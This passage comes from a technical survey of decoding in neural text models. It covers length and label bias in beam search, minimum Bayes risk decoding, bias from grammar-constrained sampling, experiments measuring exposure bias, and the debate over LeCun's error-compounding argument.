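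Banning very short outputs did not solve the problem either. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were only 30 to 50% as long. But when they fixed the length to that of the reference, on about half of the test set, exact search scored 37.9 and ordinary beam search 37.0. More probable outputs were therefore slightly better when the length was right. The model's probabilities are unreliable mainly for comparing outputs of different lengths.

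Beam search can also return an empty output when length plays no part. Andor and colleagues shortened sentences with a model that marks each word as kept or deleted, so every output takes the same number of decisions. For a sentence about Pervez Musharraf's first appearance in court, their locally normalised model gave a probability of 0.16 to deleting every word and 0.13 to the greedy decoder's output. Beam search found the more probable output, so this was not a search error. The globally normalised model gave the empty output a probability below 0.0001. Andor and colleagues blame label bias, and their model does use only a window of words around the current one. Presumably each further deletion becomes nearly certain once the model has deleted the opening words.

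### Label bias, exposure bias or the wrong target

*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) also attributes short translations to label bias. Once an output has ended, its only continuation is nothing, with probability one. It therefore keeps all of its probability, like a path through the single-exit states of an MEMM, while every longer output goes on losing some. For the sentence "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", their model gave the empty translation a log-probability of −10.1, or about 1 in 24,000. The empty translation ranked 622nd among the possible first steps, but by the third step the correct translation had fallen below it. To avoid this, the model would have to make stopping at the first step less probable than the whole correct translation, which it has not yet written. Murray and Chiang describe this as a "budget" that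 the model must guess.

Eikema and Aziz argue that standard translation models do not have label bias because they read the whole source sentence first. Murray and Chiang agree that the models read the whole source first, but argue that they can still overestimate a prefix, and expect this to happen more with little training data. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what "label bias" means. Translation models have it if the term means that a locally normalised model cannot take back an early overestimate, but not if it means a limit on what the model can represent.

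Ordinary training choices can produce such misestimates. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) points to label smoothing, which lowers the probability of each reference token by about 0.05. For a thirty-token translation, a drop from 0.90 to 0.85 per token cuts the total probability from 0.042 to 0.0076, below that of an empty output at 0.01. Pavel Sountsov and Sunita Sarawagi had argued in 2016 that local normalisation, regularisation and finite data together make a model underestimate the margin between correct translations and shorter ones.

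Koehn and Knowles lean toward exposure bias as the explanation. They suspect that a wide beam admits unlikely first words, which leave the model with a prefix unlike any seen in training, and they suggest training on more than correct prefixes. Chaojun Wang and Rico Sennrich also linked the beam problem to exposure bias in their 2020 study of hallucinated translations. Exposure bias may explain some bad continuations, but it cannot explain empty outputs. The model produces an empty output by predicting the end of the sequence right after the empty prefix, and every training example begins with that prefix.

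Noise in the training data can also make a model copy the source sentence instead of translating it. Myle Ott and colleagues, in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), found that some reference translations were copies of the source. A model trained on such data gives a low probability to starting a copy but a high one to continuing it. A wide beam can keep the unlikely first word in the search until the high probabilities of the later words make the copy score better than a translation. On English to French, the share of outputs that were copies rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

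Eikema and Aziz conclude more generally that the mode, the single most probable output, is the wrong thing to look for. They trained transformers to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples per sentence. On sentences from the same source as the training data, the samples covered 16% to 58% of the total probability on average. On Nepali and Sinhala test sentences from elsewhere, they covered less than 1%. The samples matched the references fairly well in length and word statistics, while beam search outputs were usually too short. Depending on the languages and the test set, 3% to 33% of sentences had an empty output among their 1,000 samples, and it appeared only about once. An output with a probability of about 0.001 can easily be the mode when thousands of good translations share the rest.

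This argument is persuasive because it does not assume any fault in the model. If one in a hundred reference translations in a corpus were empty by mistake, a perfect model of that corpus would give the empty output a probability of 0.01. The empty output would then be the mode for any sentence whose good translations each had a probability below 0.01. A globally normalised model that matched the same data would have the same mode. Model errors still matter, though, since the larger transformer had half as many empty modes. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge the whole distribution, but investigates what causes bad modes and whether searching for probable outputs can still be useful.

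### Corrections for length

The simplest remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability of an output by its length. In the thirty-token example this compares an average of 0.8 per token with 0.01, and the translation wins easily. A word reward instead adds a constant $\gamma$ to the log-probability for every token. Murray and Chiang tune it on a few hundred to a thousand sentences with the rule

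$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma+\eta\,(|e^*|-|\hat e|),$$

where $|e^*|$ is the length of the reference, $|\hat e|$ that of the system's output and $\eta$ a step size. The reward grows when outputs are too short and shrinks when they are too long. The corrected scores no longer come from probabilities that sum to one at each step, so Murray and Chiang regard the result as a globally normalised model with one extra parameter. The table gives their BLEU scores for Russian to English.

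| Beam size | No correction | Length without correction, relative to reference | Word reward | Length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.5 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.7 | 25.3 |

Without a correction, 37.3% of the outputs were empty at a beam size of 1,000. Both corrections removed most of the loss, which supports the claim that the beam problem is largely a length problem. But the best reward depends on the beam size, falling from 0.716 at 10 to 0.562 at 1,000. Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search with length normalisation produced outputs of roughly the right length but scored 36.4 BLEU, below the 37.0 of plain beam search on the same sentences. They concluded that length normalisation treats only the symptom.

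### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz's alternative to the mode is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which speech researchers introduced before neural translation. With $S$ samples $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(S)}$ as both the candidates and the stand-ins for the reference, the rule is

$$y^*=\arg\max_{h\in\{y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(S)}\}}\ \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}u(y^{(s)},h).$$

The utility $u$ measures how similar two outputs are. Suppose it is the share of words that match position by position, and the model produces three samples, all different.

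| Candidate | Match with "the ship left the harbour" | Match with "the ship left the port" | Match with "a boat left the port" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ship left the harbour | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| the ship left the port | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| a boat left the port | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.67 |

The three samples are tied by count, but the second has the most in common with the others. An empty fourth sample would match only itself and average 0.25, against 0.60 for the second. It would not be chosen even if it were the model's most probable output.

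Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples, with the METEOR translation metric as the utility. The table shows METEOR scores averaged over both translation directions. The last column shows the score of the best sample, chosen using the reference.

| Languages and test sentences | One sample | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, held out from training data | 18.6 | 23.1 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
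| German, separate test set | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, held out | 29.5 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, separate test set | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The method helped on average where training data was scarce and the model was uncertain, but not when translating from Nepali or Sinhala into English on the separate test set. Beam search remained better for German. Thirty samples require 900 comparisons per sentence. The samples must also include a decent translation, and the last column shows that they usually do.

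### Generic replies in dialogue

Dialogue systems that use beam search tend to give bland replies even with length normalisation. Wang, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, attribute this to label bias. After "Mr", for example, many names are plausible and each gets a small share of the probability, whereas a stock phrase has few alternatives at each step, so its tokens all have high probabilities.

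Their remedy adds a sequence-level loss to the usual next-token loss. It treats the true reply and the candidates from beam search as classes, and scores each by averaging the network's raw scores before the softmax. This loss can therefore adjust the part of the score that the softmax cancels without much damage to the model's predictions, and perplexity rose only from 19.69 to 20.16. Human ratings of how specific and sensible the replies were, on a scale of 0 to 2, rose from 0.71 to 1.15, compared with 1.53 for replies written by people. A version that used log-probabilities instead of raw scores reached only 0.84.

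To measure label bias, Wang, Liu and Liu ranked the true reply among 50 generic sentences, such as "What do you do for a living?", chosen without looking at the conversation. The true reply's average rank was 44.7 with the ordinary model and 35.1 with the new one, while a random order would put it around 26th. The test shows that generic sentences score too highly for good dialogue, but it doesn't show that local normalisation is the cause. Even a perfect model of human conversation might give a common question more probability than one specific reply, because the probability of specific replies is split among thousands of variants.

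### Forcing an output into a format

Language models in 2026 mostly sample rather than search for the most probable output. But they often have to produce a database query, a function call or JSON, and enforcing the format brings back the original label bias problem. The usual technique, constrained decoding, sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, list OpenAI's API and the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar among the systems that work this way.

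Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Without constraints, it reaches a valid ending 1% of the time after A and always after B. If an engineer sampled freely and threw away invalid outputs, the valid outputs starting with A would make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all attempts, and those starting with B would make up 0.1. A would then start 0.009/0.109, or 8%, of the valid outputs. Step-by-step masking allows A because a valid ending exists, then forces the model into that ending, so 90% of its outputs start with A.

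Let $Z_i$ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $i$. Masking divides by $Z_i$ at each step, so it gives a valid output $s$ the probability

$$P_{\text{mask}}(s)=\frac{P(s)}{\prod_i Z_i}.$$

*AdapTrack* (2025) uses the same products to show how masking distorts the ratio between two valid outputs. After A, $Z$ is 0.01, and dividing by it cancels the evidence that A was a bad start. The "rib" path lost the evidence of the letter o in the same way. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a rule that no word may exceed five letters. Under this rule, a model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then have no good way to continue.

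The correct probability of the next token $v$ after a prefix $w$ needs a look ahead. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states it as

$$p(v\mid w,\text{valid})=p(v\mid w)\,\frac{h(wv)}{h(w)},$$

where $h$ is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from a given prefix, ends with a valid output. For A this gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.109, the same 8%. The ratio corresponds to the backward sums $\beta$ that turn a CRF into an equivalent local model. Computing $h$ exactly would mean adding up all valid continuations, which is infeasible for a large language model.

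The distortion from masking has an upper limit. The correct probability of an output $s$ is $P(s)/P(\text{valid})$, where $P(\text{valid})$ is the chance that the unconstrained model produces something valid. Dividing this by the masked probability $P_{\text{mask}}(s)$ gives $\prod_i Z_i/P(\text{valid})$, which is at most $1/P(\text{valid})$. The KL divergence from the correct distribution to the masked one is therefore at most $\ln(1/P(\text{valid}))$. If the model gets the format right 95% of the time without masking, the limit is 0.05 nats. In the example with A and B, the limit is 2.2 nats and the actual divergence is 1.8. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any chance of invalid output, some model and constraint produce a distortion of this order.

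Researchers who work on constrained decoding usually don't call this label bias. Dang and colleagues call it "sampling bias", Ye and colleagues describe bias in the output distribution, and Lipkin and colleagues describe a distorted global distribution. "Label bias" now also means a model's preference for certain answers regardless of the question, as in *Beyond Performance* (2024), a study of ten language models on 279 classification tasks. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that answers with more tokens get lower probabilities, and corrects for this with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is length normalisation.

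### Sampling the right valid outputs

Ye and colleagues correct the masked distribution by rejecting some of its outputs. Their algorithm draws a valid output by masking, multiplies the $Z_i$ along the way, and accepts the output with a probability equal to their product. In the example, it draws A 90% of the time but accepts it only 1% of the time, and it always accepts B. A then makes up the correct 8% of accepted outputs. This takes about nine attempts on average, as many as sampling freely until an output is valid. If the algorithm has accepted nothing after a set number of attempts, it draws a new batch of valid outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to its product, so it always returns a valid output.

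Sequential Monte Carlo applies the correction while the outputs are incomplete. It extends several partial outputs in parallel, weights each by its latest $Z_i$, and redraws the set in proportion to the weights, which tends to duplicate outputs with high weights and drop the others. If nine of ten partial outputs start with A and one with B, the next step gives each A a weight of 0.01 and B a weight of 1. Each place in the redrawn set then goes to B with probability 1/1.09, or about 92%, which is the correct share. Lipkin and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the weights. Their algorithm checks the constraint only on the tokens it draws, rather than on a vocabulary of over 100,000, and estimates $Z_i$ from the ones it rejects.

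Dang and colleagues improve how the partial outputs grow. One version masks every token that cannot lead to a valid output within the length limit. Under ordinary masking, a model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. A second version also trains a hidden Markov model (HMM) to imitate the language model, because the sum over valid endings can be computed for an HMM. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter model wrote a database query that returned the right result.

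| Partial outputs in parallel | Ordinary masking | Masking with length limit | With hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

Using eight partial outputs instead of one raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points, so the distortion does lower accuracy on this task. With eight, the better ways of extending outputs added at most two points. In a separate test, the hidden Markov model slowed generation by a factor of 3 to 10, depending on its size, while ordinary masking slowed it by 8%.

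Other methods estimate $h$ in advance. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a format that allows 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. A model that picks every digit at random should produce 00000 once in 17 valid outputs, but under masking it does so half the time. To correct this, the method samples 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each format, records which are valid, and trains a small classifier to predict validity from the next token and the state of the parser that does the masking. During generation, it multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the classifier's prediction. The correction is approximate because prefixes that leave the parser in the same state get the same correction, even if the language model would continue them differently.

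They tested it on 14 grammars for expressions on binary numbers. The table gives the average KL divergence from the correct distribution and the average time per output.

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| Logistic regression on parser state and next token | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| Logistic regression on next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

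Kanghee Park and colleagues published ASAp in 2024. It removes each invalid output it meets from the distribution and samples again, so it is exact in the limit. It must discover every invalid output separately, which is slow when there are many, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains. Özgü and colleagues stopped it at 100 samples per grammar, so its poor result reflects that cutoff. Their own method did less well on database queries, where plain masking was best on one of the four they tried. They measured how close outputs were to the model's own distribution, not whether the answers were right, so the table does not show how much users would gain.

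Some formats are too complicated for these methods. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) requires programs to be meaningful as well as grammatical, and finds that estimating $h$ is infeasible in that setting. *GrammarRL* (2026) avoids the estimate by training the model with reinforcement learning with the constraint mask applied, so that the model learns which prefixes lead to good valid outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. Diffusion language models predict the masked positions independently at each step, so *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) can sum exactly over the states of the constraint's automaton, much as a CRF sums over labels.

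Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) shows that, with a grammar mask, this procedure still samples from the masked distribution rather than the correct one.

### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Top-k sampling, which keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling also mask tokens, but they use the model's own probabilities to choose which ones to exclude. The intended effect is to make a text impossible if it contains a token excluded at its step.

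The other change is a side effect of rescaling at every step. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.5 as the first token, and the 40 most probable next tokens hold half of the probability after A and all of it after B. Under the full model, a third of the texts that stay within the top 40 begin with A, but top-k sampling with $k=40$ starts half of its texts with A. It thus favours texts that pass through steps where the model is uncertain, the opposite of beam search's bias.

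Nucleus sampling limits the effect at a single step, because a threshold of 0.95 keeps $Z_i$ at or above 0.95. But over 100 tokens the product of the $Z_i$ can lie anywhere between 0.006 and 1, so the relative probability of two texts can shift by a factor of up to 169. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Chatbot users want readable text and have no reason to want the full model's distribution restricted to a nucleus. Özgü and colleagues wanted to recover the model's own distribution over valid outputs, so they switched off both kinds of truncation in their experiments.

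## Measuring exposure bias in trained models, 2019 to 2025

Researchers designed scheduled sampling, reward training and training through beam search partly to reduce exposure bias. The gains from these methods don't measure the harm it does, because scheduled sampling also adds noise to the prefixes, and reward training changes both the prefixes and the loss. By 2019, few of the many alternatives to maximum likelihood for open-ended text had clearly beaten it. Several groups therefore tried to measure how much exposure bias harms a model trained with maximum likelihood.

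### Real prefixes against generated ones

He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, the final version of their 2019 preprint, used a simple test. If a model's own prefixes harm its output, it should write better after real text. Their procedure was:

1. Take the first 20 tokens of a real Wikipedia article as a prompt.
2. Extend the prompt by a prefix of up to 100 tokens, which either comes from the real article or is the model's own continuation.
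3. Let the model write 20 more tokens by plain sampling.
4. Score these 20 tokens and compare the two cases.

The first ratio, EB-M, divides the score of the model's continuations of real prefixes by the score of its continuations of generated ones, so a value above 1 means real prefixes help. The scores include BLEU, computed against 10,000 passages of unseen Wikipedia text instead of one reference. EB-M therefore reflects whether the continuations resemble Wikipedia in general, but not whether they fit their prefixes.

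The other ratio, EB-C, covers the fit. With $P$ for the data, $Q$ for the model and $d$ for a distance between two next-token distributions, it is

$$\text{EB-C}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[d\big(Q(\cdot\mid w),P(\cdot\mid w)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[d\big(Q(\cdot\mid w),P(\cdot\mid w)\big)\big]}.$$

The numerator is the model's average error after its own prefixes $w$, and the denominator is its average error after real ones.

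Suppose that real sequences have two symbols, each A or B with equal probability. A model starts with A 90% of the time and follows A with another A 90% of the time, but predicts correctly after B. If $d$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the model's error is 0.4 after A and 0 after B. The average error is 0.2 over real prefixes, half of which are A, and 0.36 over the model's own prefixes, 90% of which are A. EB-C, the ratio of the second average to the first, is therefore 1.8. He et al. doubt that maximum likelihood would produce such a model, because if it predicts better after B, then B was probably more common in its training data, and the model should also start with B more often.

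EB-C requires the true distribution, which is unknown for real text. They therefore used a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia as the true distribution, sampled a training corpus from it, and trained a 4-layer transformer on that corpus. The table gives the ratios for three prefix lengths. For shuffled prefixes, which contain the words of a real prefix in random order, the ratio compares the model's results after real and shuffled text.

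| Ratio | 20 tokens | 60 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| EB-M, variety of the output | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| EB-C, total variation | 1.005 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| EB-C, Jensen-Shannon divergence | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| EB-M, BLEU, shuffled prefixes | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| EB-C, Jensen-Shannon divergence, shuffled prefixes | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

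Real prefixes improved the scores by about 1% or less, and the model's next-token error was at most 3% higher after its own prefixes than after real ones at any length they tried. The gain in variety was the only one that rose steadily with length, and it reached just 1%. They conclude that the harm is small and does not build up.

The BLEU-based ratio is the less sensitive of the two. Shuffling every word of the prefix raised the next-token error by nearly 90%, but BLEU was only 6 to 11% higher with real prefixes than with shuffled ones. EB-C has a weakness too, because a poor match between model and teacher lowers the ratio. The 4-layer model had a perplexity of 84 on real text, against 24 for its teacher, and its total variation distance from the teacher was about 0.3 even after real prefixes. Using the model's own prefixes added about 0.002 to a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.1,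 which gives a ratio of 1.02. The same increase would give 1.10 for a better model with a divergence of 0.02 after real prefixes.

Human ratings agreed with the automatic scores. For each setting, raters judged 250 continuations on a scale of 0 to 5, first for quality, without seeing the prefix, and then for consistency with it. Quality was 0.02 to 0.04 points higher after real prefixes, and consistency 0.11 to 0.13 points higher. Neither gap was larger with 60-token prefixes than with 20-token ones. Generated prefixes were at a disadvantage in the consistency ratings because it is harder to write a fitting continuation of a confused text.

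A low ratio doesn't mean that a model is good. They point out that a model that picks every word independently of the others has no exposure bias. They also tested ScratchGAN, a generator trained adversarially without teacher forcing. Most of its EB-C values were below 1, so it predicted better after its own prefixes than after real ones. But its designers acknowledge that it writes worse than a model trained by maximum likelihood.

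### Recovery from damaged prefixes

He and colleagues attribute their results to what they call self-recovery. Given 120 shuffled words from articles about air force officers, their model wrote a grammatical sentence about a wing commander who replaced another officer. Given 120 random words, it still produced recognisable sentence structure.

To measure recovery, they damaged a prefix by shuffling it or by replacing 30% of its tokens with random ones, then let the model write for a while before scoring the next 20 tokens. The longer the model had been writing, the less the damage affected the score. They suggest that the model's own errors distort its output a little, but that recovery keeps the distortion from growing.

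A small test in translation gave similar results. A German-to-English model that was forced to begin its output with three random words went on to translate the source sentence. For a German sentence about driving to court, one output began with "ge bor last" and ended with "i went to court".

They warn against measuring exposure bias in translation or dialogue by giving the model the start of a reference. Suppose the question is what you did yesterday and the reference is "I watched a movie". The prefix "I watched" already contains much of the answer. The model's own reply, "I went to school", is just as good but scores poorly against that reference. The same problem affects the translation test in which Korakakis and Vlachos supplied correct prefixes.

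### Generalisation by an unstated measure

Schmidt proposes that exposure bias is a failure to generalise according to a measure other than likelihood, and that researchers usually do not state this measure.

His reason, which also underlies loss mismatch, is that likelihood ignores how a model divides the probability it doesn't give to the reference. Giving probability to a sensible sentence that isn't in the test set lowers the likelihood as much as giving the same probability to "I don't know" repeated three times, but people who complain of exposure bias object only to the repetition.

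He also argues that researchers should study the problem on text generated without an input. A translation test set contains new source sentences but rarely a new translation of a source seen in training, so it tests the mapping between languages more than the generation of text. Translation systems also usually produce only one output per source, so there is no variety to test.

Schmidt trained recurrent networks on 900,000 sentences from books. His method samples training sentences from the model's own predictions, after raising the probability of words whose vectors are close to the reference word's. The table gives the average loss per sentence over three runs.

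| Training | Loss on training sentences | Loss on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 47.65 | 53.01 |
| Scheduled sampling, 99% true tokens | 48.08 | 52.90 |
| Schmidt's method | 48.06 | 52.87 |

Both alternatives fit the training sentences worse and the test sentences better, by less than 0.3%, as a regulariser would. Conditioning the ordinary model on a random code for each sentence helped more, with a test loss of 52.66. These results support Schmidt's view that many remedies for exposure bias work as regularisation. He evaluated the remedies by likelihood, so we can't tell from these results whether they improve the text by the unstated measure. He left a human evaluation to future work.

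### Translation outside the training domain

Exposure bias may do more harm when a model works on text unlike its training data. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained transformers by maximum likelihood, then fine-tuned them with minimum risk training, which uses the model's own translations as prefixes. They sampled four translations per sentence and scored them with BLEU.

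On a standard German-to-English task with 180,000 training pairs, minimum risk training raised BLEU from 34.7 to 35.2. A German-to-English model trained on medical texts was also tested on IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. A second model, trained on 100,000 pairs of legal sentences, translated German blogs into Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over three training runs.

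| Training | English, medical | English, other four domains | Romansh, law | Romansh, blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 58.3 | 9.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| then minimum risk | 58.4 | 10.2 | 52.1 | 15.9 |
| With label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 53.9 | 18.0 |
| then minimum risk | 58.8 | 12.0 | 53.9 | 18.7 |

Minimum risk training made no difference on texts like the training data. On other texts, it raised the better models' scores by 0.7 to 0.8 points, less than label smoothing had.

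Minimum risk training had a clearer effect on hallucinations, which they define as translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The medical model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", and a verse from the Koran as "Do not drive or use machines". Human judges found hallucinations in 1 to 2% of the medical translations. On unfamiliar texts, minimum risk training reduced the share from 35% to 29% without label smoothing, and from 33% to 26% with it.

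Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability that the model gives to each successive word, comparing correct translations of unfamiliar sentences with random medical sentences of the same length. After the first few words, the model trained by maximum likelihood gave both about the same probability, so a hallucination that gets past the opening words loses little probability for ignoring the source. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two. On medical sources, the first words of the correct translation were already far more probable than those of a random sentence, so few hallucinations started.

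A wide beam keeps more unlikely openings. The next table gives BLEU outside the medical domain for the models with label smoothing, followed by the share of hallucinations.

| Beam size | Maximum likelihood | Then minimum risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 (27%) | 11.3 (24%) |
| 4 | 11.2 (33%) | 12.0 (26%) |
| 50 | 9.4 (39%) | 10.9 (32%) |

Widening the beam from 4 to 50 lowered the first model's score by 1.8 points and the second's by 1.1. Minimum risk training changes both the prefixes and the loss, so reducing exposure bias may not explain the whole improvement. Isolating the effect of the prefixes would require training on the model's own translations with the same loss as the baseline. The better model still hallucinated in about a quarter of its translations, and a BLEU of 12 indicates very poor translation.

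### Accumulated error over 512 tokens

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) returned to the question of how error grows with sequence length. They treated text generation as imitation learning, where the worst-case bound on error is quadratic in length.

Arora and colleagues tested the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They used the same model, further trained on Wikipedia, as the true distribution. GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens up to a length of 512. At each step, they computed the KL divergence from the Wikipedia model to GPT-2, once after GPT-2's own prefixes and once after real ones. The excess error is the percentage by which the total divergence after GPT-2's prefixes exceeds the total after real ones.

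The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than length. The paper describes this growth as nearly quadratic, but the effect is smaller than that suggests. Under greedy decoding the excess was 61%. If this is the average over 512 tokens, the total error is about 824 times the average error after real prefixes, compared with 512 times without any accumulation and 262,144 times at the quadratic limit. If the excess also rose steadily from zero, the error on the last token was about 2.2 times what it would be after a real prefix.

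Perplexity does not measure this growth because researchers compute it on real text. Its logarithm is the average error after real prefixes plus the entropy of the text, and neither term depends on text the model generated. Two models can have the same perplexity even if one makes 60% more errors on its own output. When Arora and colleagues compared the measures over different lengths, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error after real prefixes, but only 0.40 with the average error after prefixes GPT-2 generated.

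They also compared ways of decoding. The last column measures how often the output repeats four-token sequences, and its value for human text is 0.03.

| Decoding | Excess error | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam of 5 | 70% | 0.81 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Top-k, 100 tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Top-p, 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |

They argue that the decoding method doesn't change the error after real prefixes, so accumulated error must explain why some methods give worse text. But greedy decoding could produce repetitive text even if the probabilities are right, because always choosing the most probable token removes variety. Their quality measures count only repetition and the number of different tokens, so random words would score very well. The good results for a temperature of 1.2 therefore don't establish that it gives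 the best text.

### Which disagreements are real

Arora and colleagues' excess error is nearly the same quantity as EB-C. Both divide the model's next-token error after its own prefixes by its error after real ones, so an excess of 39% corresponds to a ratio of 1.39. The results under plain sampling therefore conflict directly, but the experiments differed in several ways.

| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
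|---|---|---|
| Model tested | 4-layer transformer trained on its teacher's output | GPT-2, trained on web pages |
| Stand-in for the data | 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia | GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia |
| Longest text | 120 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Error measure | Jensen-Shannon divergence, total variation | KL divergence |
| Ratio under plain sampling | 1.00 to 1.03 | 1.39 |

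Length explains part of the difference. If the excess grows in proportion to length and reaches 39% at 512 tokens, it should be about 8% at 100 tokens, which is still more than He and colleagues found. The KL divergence is also much more sensitive than the other two measures to tokens that the model wrongly gives almost no probability. If a token's true probability is 0.01 and the model gives it 0.0001, the error adds 0.046 to the KL divergence but only 0.005 to the total variation. GPT-2 was also generating text outside its main training material, while the 4-layer model was tested against the distribution it had trained on. Wang and Sennrich's results suggest that this matters.

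Neither group applied its measure to the other's model, so it is still unclear how much error accumulates in ordinary sampling over long texts. In both measures, the model that stands in for the data never trained on the strange prefixes that the tested model produces, so its predictions there are guesses.

The findings on self-recovery and hallucination mostly do not conflict. A translation system that writes a fluent safety warning in place of a verse has recovered by any measure of general quality, but it is no longer translating the source. Human ratings in He et al. suggest the same distinction, since the gap in consistency was about three times the gap in quality. Good fluency scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has returned to the right subject.

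Schmidt disagrees with Wang and Sennrich more directly. He expected exposure bias to matter less in translation, because the model can rely on the source sentence as well as its own earlier words. Wang and Sennrich's results on the medical test set fit this expectation, but on unfamiliar sentences their model made little use of the source after the first few words.

### The constant-error argument

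The best-known claim about accumulating errors comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a talk he gave in July 2023, records the argument. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models cannot be made factual. In September 2025 he was still calling them "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

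Under this formula, Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the per-token error rate $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 tokens if it is 0.1%. Better training that halves $e$ only doubles the length a model can reach before that chance falls to a given level.

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it, which are that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. He suggests an alternative with two states, on track and off track. Let $e$ be the probability of leaving the track at each step and $r$ the probability of returning to it. The probability of being on track after $n$ steps is then

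$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $r=0$ this is LeCun's formula. For any positive $r$ it levels off at $r/(e+r)$ instead of falling to zero. The table uses $e=0.01$.

| Steps | No recovery | $r=0.01$ | $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The middle column is Kääriäinen's chain, in which a second error undoes the first. The formula with recovery gives the chance that the model is in a correct state at the end, which matters when a user reads only the final answer. LeCun's formula gives the chance that the model never makes an error, so it applies when every token must be right the first time.

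Experiments contradict all three assumptions, but some of the results are worse for the model than the assumptions imply. Arora and colleagues found that the error rate rose along the text instead of staying constant. In Qiu and colleagues' document search, a wrong passage in the query made further mistakes more likely, so errors were not independent, but the system still sometimes recovered. The models tested by He and colleagues also recovered, but only in the sense that they returned to fluent text.

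A comment on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that a model which reasons step by step can reach a wrong answer and then correct it in the text that follows. The probability of a wrong answer can therefore go down as the text gets longer, which the formula rules out.

Another commenter there replied with a version of the argument that doesn't need the formula. If the model's next-token probabilities differ at all from those of human text, then as samples get longer, the model's samples generally become exponentially less likely under the distribution of human text than real samples of the same length. The model then has to continue prefixes that are further and further from its training data.

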